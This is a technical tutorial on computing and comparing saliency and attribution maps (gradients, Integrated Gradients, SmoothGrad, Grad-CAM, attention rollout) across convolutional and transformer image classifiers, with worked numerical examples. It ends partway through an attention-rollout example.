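# Evaluating saliency and attribution methods across classifier architectures

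## What a saliency map claims, and how classifiers differ

A saliency map is an image-shaped grid of numbers that marks which parts of a picture contributed to one output of an image classifier. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the picture. The procedure that produces the numbers is an attribution method, and people use such methods to check whether a network that labels X-rays or street scenes relies on sensible evidence. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave an early version for deep networks, which ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a class. Dozens of methods have followed. Many of the newer ones combine older ones (a gradient map multiplied by an attention map, say, or a map cut down to the region that a segmentation model returns for a text prompt), and their inventors report better scores than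 the ingredients reach alone. But inventors routinely propose a method for one kind of network and rarely test it on others, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Does Explainability Transfer?*

### Class scores and the target score

An image classifier takes an image and returns one number for every class it covers. A network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, returns 1,000 of them. Most of the network is the backbone, which turns pixels into features, and a small head at the end turns the features into class scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, also known as logits. A softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

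$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

An attribution method explains a single number, the target score, which the tester has to choose. Choosing the class is fairly easy. Most testers use the class the classifier predicted, because the map for any other class describes a decision the classifier did not make. Choosing between that class's logit and its probability is harder, and people still disagree about it.

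Simonyan and colleagues used the logit when they generated images to maximise a class, because a procedure can raise the probability merely by lowering the other classes' scores. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) applies the same reasoning to maps, since a probability can drop either because the evidence for the class went away or because another class's score rose. Using the logit also avoids a numerical problem. The derivative of the probability $y_c$ with respect to its own logit is $y_c(1-y_c)$, or about 0.001 at a confidence of 0.999, so the gradient of the probability nearly vanishes on confident predictions.

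Logits have their own defect, though, because their gradients can change while the probabilities stay the same. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show this by adding the same quantity to every logit. The probabilities don't change, but the logits' gradients do if the quantity varies with the image. Two networks that behave identically around an image can therefore produce different maps of it. Lerma and Lucas prefer probabilities in general but make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives an example in which a logit-based map for "tiger cat" also highlights a boxer dog in the same photograph.

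Most methods still use the logit, so "target score" means the logit of the predicted class unless a study uses a different score. The most important requirement for a comparison is that every map explains the same score. Otherwise, the tester has changed the score as well as the method or classifier being compared.

### Why there is no answer key

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, write the classifier as a function $f$ and the attribution method as a function $g(f, x)$ that returns a relevance $S_i$ for each pixel $x_i$. Because the method takes both the network and the image as inputs, a map is a claim about what one network did with one image. A map that would look the same for any network doesn't describe what a particular network did, even if it looks sensible.

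Even for a simple linear classifier with score $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the "relevance" of a pixel has more than one meaning. It can mean $|w_i|$, which is how strongly the score responds to a change in the pixel, or $w_i x_i$, which is how much the pixel adds to the score compared with a black pixel ($x_i = 0$). Both are valid, but for a black pixel with a large weight, the first is large and the second is zero.

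Deep networks add interactions between features. Suppose a score rises by 10 only when a sail and a hull are both visible. Removing either one lowers the score by 10, so crediting each with the drop its removal causes assigns 20 points for a rise of 10. Splitting the 10 evenly seems fair, but no step in the network's computation assigns shares to pixels, so inspecting its weights and intermediate values can't confirm that split. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a pixel to be absent and which reference image to compare against. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

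Researchers can build artificial images and tasks in which they know the right evidence because they planted it. They have no such record for a real network classifying real photographs. A hand-drawn outline of a boat shows where the boat is but not what evidence the classifier used, so evaluators rely on proxies.

### What each backbone exposes

Attribution methods need different information from a network. Some need only its outputs on altered images. Others need gradients, a spatial grid of features, or a matrix of attention weights, and the backbone determines which of these exist.

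A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters over the image, layer after layer, and ends with a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid (7×7 for a 224×224 image) of how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place. The network averages each map down to one number and takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order does not matter:

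$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} F^k_{ij} + b_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c F^k_{ij}\Big) + b_c$$

The bracket on the right is a score for class $c$ at one location. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) named the grid of these scores the class activation map. The map is close to a literal breakdown of the logit over 49 locations, but the features at each location depend on a much larger area of the image than the square beneath it.

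The plain vision transformer has no such averaging step. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector called a token, and add one extra token, the class token, that corresponds to no part of the image. With 16×16-pixel patches, a 224×224 image gives 196 patch tokens and 197 tokens in all. In each layer every token produces a query, a key and a value, and the layer computes

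$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = Av,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of a query vector. Row $i$ of the attention matrix $A$ lists how much token $i$ takes from every token. ViT-B/16 (the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches) does this in 12 parallel heads in each of 12 layers, so one image produces 144 matrices of 197×197 weights. The head then reads the class from the final state of the class token alone.

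This has two consequences for attribution. First, the class token's row of $A$ holds one weight per patch, so it can be laid out as a map. Second, the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the decision, so the gradient there is zero, and Nishankar and colleagues had to take their activation maps from the input of the last block instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens works about as well as using a class token once the learning rate is changed, so a model labeled "ViT" in a results table may not have a class-token row.

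Swin, a hierarchical transformer by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021; *Swin Transformer*), has no class token. It starts from 4×4-pixel patches, which give a 56×56 grid of tokens, and computes attention only within windows of 7×7 tokens. The next layer shifts the windows by three tokens so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, the network merges each 2×2 group of tokens into one, which shrinks the grid from 56 to 28 to 14 to 7 tokens on a side. It then averages the last grid and applies a linear classifier, as ResNet-50 does, so its output end closely resembles that of a convolutional network. Its first-stage attention matrices are 64 separate 49×49 blocks per head, and no row at any stage belongs to a token that represents the decision.

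Linear-attention models go further and never form the matrix. *EfficientViT* (2022) replaces the softmax with a simpler function $\phi$, which sets negative values to zero. *HSMLA* (2026), a later design that borrows this attention, writes the output for token $i$ in a form equivalent to

$$O_i = \frac{\phi(Q_i)\,\sum_j \phi(K_j)^\top V_j}{\phi(Q_i)\,\sum_j \phi(K_j)^\top}$$

Neither sum depends on $i$, so the layer computes both once and reuses them for every query. Computation therefore grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically. Multiplying the queries and keys afterwards would reconstruct pairwise weights, but the network never used them in that form, and there would still be no class token whose row could be read. That leaves the 7×7 feature grid at the end of the network.

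CLIP changes the score instead of the layout. It pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, trained so that an image and its caption land close together in a shared space. To use it as a classifier, one writes a sentence $p(c)$ for each class, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives the usual template, "A photo of a {label}". The class score is the cosine similarity

$$s_c(x) = \frac{f_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(p(c))}{\lVert f_{\text{img}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_{\text{text}}(p(c))\rVert}$$

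which CLIP scales by a temperature before the softmax. CLIP's original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes the text encoder as a generator of weights for a linear classifier. That is a helpful way to think of it, because it shows what the choice of words does: "a photo of a boat" and "a boat on the water" give different weights, hence different target scores, on the same image and the same backbone. The image encoder can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and it exposes whatever that design exposes.

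| Classifier | What the class score comes from | Attention weights | Final spatial grid at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | average of the feature maps | none | 7×7 |
| ViT-B/16 | class token | 197×197, all tokens | 14×14 patch tokens |
| Swin-B | average of the feature maps | 49×49, inside each window | 7×7 |
| EfficientViT | pooled feature maps | never formed as a matrix | 7×7 |
| CLIP with ViT-B/32 | similarity of image and text embeddings | 50×50, all tokens | 7×7 patch tokens |

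These differences affect which methods can be used in practice. Nishankar and colleagues tested eight backbones but could properly run their two attention-based methods only on ViT-B/16.

### The boat and the water

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image regions in one long vector and applies a linear rule to it. Their average precision on the class "boat" was fairly close, at 77.2% for the network and 70.9% for the Fisher vector classifier, but their maps were very different. The network's relevance lay mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on the water below it. Bach and colleagues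 expected the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water.

One reason to trust the map that highlights water is a general test of the Fisher vector maps, in which scrambling image regions in order of relevance lowered the score faster than scrambling them in random order. There is more direct evidence for the "horse" class, where the same classifier's maps highlighted a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images carried this tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that cutting out the tag weakened the horse score considerably, and that pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

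If a classifier recognises boats from the surrounding water, a map that marks the water is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier used. But it scores badly on localization, which measures how much of a map falls on the annotated object. A map that marks the boat scores very well on localization but is wrong about the classifier, and anyone who believed it would expect the classifier to recognise a boat in a dry dock.

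Stability is separate from both. A stable method returns nearly the same map when the photograph is brightened too slightly to change the prediction. A method that drew the same blob in the middle of every picture would be perfectly stable, and would even localize tolerably because photographers tend to centre their subjects, but its maps would contain no information about the network. The prediction has to stay the same because, if the brighter photograph alters what the classifier computes, a faithful map ought to change too. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual notion of stability largely ignores changes in the model's output.

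Measurements on real networks show the same split. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), some maps from the final layer of a ResNet-18 did well on a test that deletes the marked pixels, despite poor localization. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 on brain scans with an extra objective that rewards consistent maps. The share of maps whose peak fell inside the tumour rose from 27.2% to 36.0%. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. They used one random seed and one attribution method, and compared two trained networks rather than two methods on the same network, so the result is only indirect evidence about rival methods. It is still enough to show that calling a new map "better" is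 incomplete without specifying the property.

### A gain on one backbone

Call the maps that go into a combination its component maps and the result the combined map. Its gain is its score minus the score of the best component, on the same backbone and the same images:

$$\text{gain} = s(\text{combined}) - \max_i\, s(\text{component}_i)$$

The gain from combining saliency maps should be measured against the higher-scoring component. With invented numbers, if two components score 0.50 and 0.58 on ViT-B/16 and the combined map scores 0.62, the gain is 0.04. Quoting 0.12, the difference from the weaker component, would overstate the gain. Now suppose that on Swin-B the components score 0.41 and 0.60 and the combined map scores 0.57. The combined map still beats the weaker component, but a Swin-B user would do better to use the stronger one alone.

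A combined map's advantage on one backbone transfers to a second if it reappears there when the components are recomputed and the target score and images are held fixed. Nishankar and colleagues found that method rankings change with the backbone, so the component to beat may differ each time. Some components are also missing from some backbones. ResNet-50 and Swin have no class token, so a combination that multiplies by the class token's attention row can't be computed on them without a substitute, which makes it a somewhat different method from the one that won.

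Testing for it means computing each component map correctly for the given backbone, combining the maps by a rule fixed beforehand, scoring every map on each property separately, and only then comparing across backbones. The order of these four steps is hard to change.

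## Computing gradient and activation maps

Most component maps start from a derivative of the target class score. Backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the error during training, can also compute how each pixel affects a class score. Gradient maps take the derivative with respect to the pixels, which gives fine detail. Activation maps such as Grad-CAM take it with respect to a coarse grid of features deep inside the network. Gradient maps work on any backbone that passes gradients back to the image, but Grad-CAM needs a feature grid, and on a transformer the tester has to choose one.

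### Plain gradients

For a target score $S_c$ and an image $x$, the plain gradient map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the class score changes with one colour value of one pixel. A colour image has three entries per pixel, which the tester has to reduce to one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value.

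Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the dataset. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest that this is because the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background gets negative gradients and a white ball on a darker background gets positive ones. On handwritten digits that are always white, the sign carries information about the class. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the map at its 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest almost black. Capping is fine for display, but it gives the top 1% of pixels the same value, so evaluations that rank pixels need the uncapped map.

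Saturation is a more serious problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no attribution to the network's only input. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, doesn't help because $2 \times 0 = 0$.

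### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along a path. The tester picks a baseline image $x'$ to stand for the absence of evidence, usually a black image, and fades it into the real image in a straight line. With $F$ as the target score, pixel $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

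In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the rise in the output.

That match is general. By the chain rule, the score changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating from baseline to image gives

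$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property, called completeness, allows a check on the computation. Software approximates the integral by averaging over points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough to bring the total within 5%. If the total is further off, the tester should add points. With a black baseline and a single point at the image itself, the method reduces to gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey note.

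The completeness check doesn't show whether the right pixels received the credit. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, attributes 0.5 to each. Both sets of attributions sum to 1 and so pass the check, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

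Sundararajan et al. (2017) defend the straight-line path in integrated gradients with a theorem: among methods that use a single path, it is the only one that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and give other sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method. Each of these results supports using integrated gradients only if the tester accepts all of its axioms.

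In practice the baseline matters more. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the image equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black ball on a white background gets no attribution, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. A noise image can also serve as the baseline, though Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that a black image may give cleaner edges. They also recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the full prediction score. Their $F$ ranges from 0 to 1, like a probability, but the logit of a black image can be far from zero, so a tester who explains logits should report $F(x')$ along with the map.

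### Averaging over noise

Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues followed the partial derivatives of one pixel while adding noise too faint for a person to notice. The prediction stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, computes a gradient map $G_k$ for each of $n$ noisy copies of the image and averages them:

$$\bar{G} = \frac{G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_n}{n}, \qquad G_k = M_c(x + \epsilon_k)$$

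Here $\epsilon_k$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn afresh for each copy.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the image's range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They chose these settings by looking at maps, mostly from one network, Inception v3. They inspected 200 random images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, but they did not measure faithfulness. Averaging could also make a map look cleaner by removing something the network uses.

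Given enough samples, SmoothGrad's average of signed gradients is the gradient of the classifier's average score over noisy copies of the image. It therefore explains a smoothed model rather than the deployed classifier. A map labelled "SmoothGrad" may instead average the absolute values of the gradients, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model.

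VarGrad keeps the noisy copies but takes the variance of their gradients. Seo and colleagues give a formula in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) that is equivalent to

$$V = \frac{(G_1 - \bar{G})^2 + \dots + (G_n - \bar{G})^2}{n}$$

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies around an input, rather than how large it is. For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so the VarGrad map is zero at every pixel, including those with the largest weights. Seo and colleagues concluded more generally that VarGrad captures higher-order derivatives and is independent of the gradient itself, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) repeats this result. A bright pixel in a VarGrad map is one where the network's sensitivity is unstable, which may be useful to know but is a poor measure of importance.

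Noise averaging also works with other methods. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients by computing a full map for each noisy copy and averaging the maps. This differs from averaging a single Integrated Gradients map with a single SmoothGrad map. The averaged attributions add up to the average score of the noisy copies minus the baseline's score, so the completeness check has to use that average. With 50 copies and 100 path points per copy, the method takes 5,000 gradient computations per image.

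### Newer paths

Along the straight path from black to the full image, a classifier often becomes confident early, and the rest of the path then contributes noisy gradients from a region where the score hardly changes. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight path with one that changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step. The attributions still satisfy completeness, because the chain-rule argument works for any path between the same two images.

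Two methods from 2026 take this further. Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, dispense with the baseline. Their method, SIGMA, starts at the image and walks towards lower confidence in the predicted class. At each step it adds a random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern, compares the two confidences, and moves in the direction that lowers confidence. It then computes a gradient map $g_k$ at the new image $\theta_k$ and rescales that map so that its entries sum to the confidence just lost:

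$$\phi = \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k\,\frac{f(\theta_{k-1}) - f(\theta_k)}{\sum_i g_k^{(i)}}$$

The walk stops when confidence falls below 1%, and the final map averages seven walks. The method is designed to give little weight to steps on which confidence barely changes.

SIGMA's completeness deserves less credit than that of Integrated Gradients, however, because it comes from the division, which would make almost any map complete. The denominator is also a sum of positive and negative numbers. If it is near zero, one step can dominate the map, and if it is negative while confidence falls, the signs of that step flip. The last image in the walk still looks like the original to a person, but the network's confidence is almost zero, so the image is effectively an adversarial example. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against adversarial baselines because artifacts of the baseline can end up in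 the map.

Henry and colleagues measured how quickly a classifier's confidence returns as the highest-ranked pixels reappear, using 1,000 ImageNet images. On three convolutional networks, SIGMA beat the best rival path method by 0.01 (ResNet-50), 0.04 (InceptionV3) and 0.01 (MobileNetV2). On a vision transformer it scored 0.75, slightly below plain Integrated Gradients at 0.76. SIGMA may also be slow, but the timings in the supplement to *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* conflict. One comparison gives about 40 seconds for one walk against 5 for Integrated Gradients, and another gives 27 seconds for seven walks against 42, so the method is worth timing again if speed matters.

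Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, keep the baseline but object to the images in between. A photograph in which only some pixels have moved looks like nothing in the training data, and a network's gradients there may mean little. They therefore use a variational autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short code and decodes it again. The path runs from the baseline's code to the image's code, and at each step it changes only the code entries that currently affect the score least. Decoding gives a series of plausible images $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$, and the attribution of pixel $i$ is

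$$\sum_k \frac{\partial f(\tilde{x}^{(k)})}{\partial x_i}\,\big(\tilde{x}^{(k+1)}_i - \tilde{x}^{(k)}_i\big)$$

They scored each map by taking the area under the classifier's confidence curve as the top pixels are restored and subtracting the area as they are removed. Their method scored highest in eight of the nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers, but all three classifiers were convolutional. The map also depends on the second network, an autoencoder. With four different autoencoders on ResNet-18 and ImageNet, the score ranged from 0.233 to 0.264, and the lowest is below the 0.254 that Guided Integrated Gradients reached in the main comparison. The lowest-scoring autoencoder reproduced images most accurately, so reconstruction error is not a good guide for choosing one.

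Neither paper gives much reason to abandon plain Integrated Gradients when testing a ViT. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that on ImageNet their method still restores confidence less well than Grad-CAM, which requires much less computation.

### Grad-CAM by hand

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional networks. It takes one layer's feature maps $A^k$, each of height $H$ and width $W$, and asks how much the target score depends on each map. To a first approximation, the features contribute $\sum_k\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$ to the score, where $g^k_{ij} = \partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$. Grad-CAM replaces the separate gradients in each map with their average and keeps the sum over maps at each location:

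$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only evidence for the class. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has two 2×2 feature maps,

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

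and the classifier averages each map, multiplies the averages by 2 and −1, and adds the results. Both averages are 1, so the logit is $2 - 1 = 1$. Raising any cell of $A^1$ by one unit raises that map's average by a quarter and the logit by 0.5, so $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. By the same reasoning $\alpha_2 = -0.25$, and

$$0.5A^1 - 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

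The top right cell is zero because evidence for and against the class cancels there. The bottom right cell counts against the class, but the ReLU sets its negative value to zero, so the map doesn't show this.

The original class activation map for the same network is $2A^1 - A^2$, which is four times the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. The two maps are proportional whenever a classifier averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, because every gradient in map $k$ then equals $w_k^c/HW$. So on ResNet-50's last layer, Grad-CAM and the class activation map differ only in scale and in the ReLU, and combining them adds little information.

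The equality fails if the target is a probability, since the gradient then subtracts a weighted average of every class's weights. It also fails at earlier layers, where gradients vary within a map. Suppose the gradients for $A^1$ were 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. Their average would still be 0.5, so Grad-CAM would highlight the top row even though the score doesn't respond to the features there.

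Grad-CAM++, which Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the plain average with

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^k_{ij}\big), \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2 + (g^k_{ij})^3\sum_{u,v}A^k_{uv}}$$

with $a^k_{ij} = 0$ where the gradient is zero. The general formula uses second and third derivatives. They become powers of $g$ if the score passes through an exponential and is locally linear in the features, and this version leaves out a positive factor that all maps share. The aim is to stop maps that respond to a small area from losing out to maps that respond to a large one.

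In the example, $a^1_{ij} = 1/(2 + 0.5 \times 4) = 0.25$ and $w_1 = 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. With the same gradients but a total activation of 1 instead of 4, $w_1$ would be 0.8. All the gradients of $A^2$ are negative, so $w_2 = 0$ and the final map is $0.5A^1$. The top right cell is now 0.5 because Grad-CAM++ discards the negative gradients, so the evidence against the class in $A^2$ no longer cancels the evidence for it in $A^1$.

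### Grad-CAM on a transformer

Several tensors in a transformer block could serve as $A^k$. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. The last column of the table follows from the structure of a plain ViT, which processes each token separately after the final attention step and classifies using only the class token.

| Label | Tensor | Does it carry patch information to the score in the last block? |
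|---|---|---|
| F1 | tokens after the first normalization, before attention | yes |
| F2 | attention weights | only the class token's row |
| F3 | output of each attention head | only through the class token |
| F4 | tokens after the second normalization | no |
| F5 | output of the feedforward layers | no |
| F6 | output of the whole block | no |

The Grad-CAM map is blank at F6 in the last block because the patch tokens' gradients there are all zero. At F1, the patches still influence the class token through attention, so their gradients are usable. The popular library pytorch-grad-cam uses F1 on transformers, but the tester still has to choose the block.

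The tester also chooses how to pool the gradients. One option is to average them over the patch tokens, as Grad-CAM averages over locations. The other is to take the gradient at the class token and use it to weight the patch features. The class-token option produces a map even at F6, where changing the patch features would not affect the prediction. That map marks patches whose features resemble those that raise the class score, so it is weak evidence of what the classifier used.

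Arranging transformer tokens back into a grid is mostly bookkeeping, but mistakes are easy to miss. In ViT-B/16, the patch tokens fill a 14×14 grid row by row once the class token is removed. DeiT also has a distillation token, which must be removed as well. In Swin's early stages, tensors taken from inside an attention layer are grouped by window, so reading them row by row would scramble the map. With F2, each attention head produces a map, and combining the heads before the ReLU gives a different result from combining them after it.

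Transformers that average their tokens avoid the blank map. In Swin, every token in the last grid receives the same share of the gradient, and Grad-CAM taken after the final normalization matches the class activation map, as it does on ResNet-50. The meaning of a location in the map is less certain. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the classification layer to each cell of the last grid and checked whether cells outside the object's box predicted the object's class. On Swin, at least one outside cell did so in 89.2% of images, but in only 35.8% when the object was covered. On ResNet-50, the figures were 34.5% and 28.7%. Attention had apparently carried evidence from the object into the background, so a bright cell in a Swin map may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the image.

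### What papers leave out

Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 already has 144 versions, given a choice of six tensors, 12 blocks and two ways of pooling gradients. Wall and colleagues computed maps across this range for one photograph of a terrier that the network classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last block. One photograph isn't enough to determine which version is most faithful, but the variation gives an author a lot of room to pick a flattering map.

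They then searched Google Scholar to see how papers adapt Grad-CAM to transformers. The search, limited to NeurIPS and two publishers of computer vision and engineering papers, returned more than 550 papers, of which 175 applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. Most did not fully explain how they adapted the method. Of the 175 papers, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library, and 13 cited nothing on Grad-CAM. Another 18 cited a suitable adaptation without saying that they had used it. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work as its basis, and they used 13 different adaptations.

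The audit measures reporting, so it doesn't show that the other 149 papers have bad maps. Some may have released code that supplies all the missing details. In 135 of the 175 papers, Grad-CAM was also only an illustration. The omission matters more when a paper compares methods. Wall and colleagues point out that Chefer, Gur and Wolf, whose 2021 method for transformers is a common reference point, treated the class token's row in the last attention layer as the feature map because they had found no better way to apply Grad-CAM. A method that beats this baseline might show no gain over a stronger version of Grad-CAM.

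A reproducible description can be as short as this: "ViT-B/16; logit of the predicted class; tokens after the first normalization in block 12; gradients averaged over the 196 patch tokens; class token removed; weighted sum over 768 channels, then ReLU; 14×14 grid in row order; bilinear upsampling to 224×224; values scaled to the range 0 to 1." If the map uses attention weights, the description must also specify which row of the attention matrix is used and how the heads are combined. For CLIP, it must include the exact prompts and whether the score is taken before or after the softmax.

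Among pixel methods, an Integrated Gradients map is underspecified without the baseline, the number of path points and the remaining completeness error, and a SmoothGrad map is underspecified without the noise level, the number of copies and the point at which the author took absolute values. In a test across backbones, the tester should fix all of these, and the rule for choosing the layer on each network, before looking at any maps. Otherwise some component maps will be tuned more than others, and part of any gain will come from that difference.

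## Computing attention maps and weighting them with gradients

A plain vision transformer's attention weights can also be used as maps. Plotting the class token's row from the last layer takes only a forward pass. The map often looks sensible, but the weights leave out too much to count as an attribution. Most of the methods below try to add what is missing, usually with gradients.

### What an attention weight leaves out

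A toy transformer has three tokens: the class token and two patches. In one attention head of the last layer, the class token gives weight 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to patch 1 and 0.6 to patch 2. The head's output for the class token is the weighted sum of the three tokens' value vectors. If those vectors are the single numbers 1, 4 and 1, patch 1 adds 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to the output and patch 2 adds only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, although patch 2 has three times the weight.

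The layer then adds this output to the class token it started with, through a residual connection. That token already holds information from earlier layers, which the last layer's weights don't show. Earlier layers have also mixed information between patches, so the token for "patch 2" no longer represents that patch alone. The weights also don't depend on the class being explained, because the network computes them before any class score. "Cat" and "dog" therefore get the same map, and a large weight may mark evidence against the class. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores.

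Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well attention weights reflect each word's influence on a small text model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking with the class token's attention weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first of six layers, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

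### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to account for the residual connection and the mixing. Let $X$ hold the tokens that enter a layer. If one ignores the value vectors and the feedforward part, the layer returns $X + AX = (A + I)X$, where $A$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rows of $A + I$ sum to 2, so rollout halves them and multiplies the layers together:

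$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Each entry of the product sums the weights of all paths from one input token to one final token, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

In the toy example, suppose the first of two layers has

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

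The class token's row in the second layer is $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$, as before, which becomes $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$. One step of rollout gives

$$0.6\,(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1\,(0, 0.7, 0.3) + 0.3\,(0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.39, 0.28, 0.33)$$

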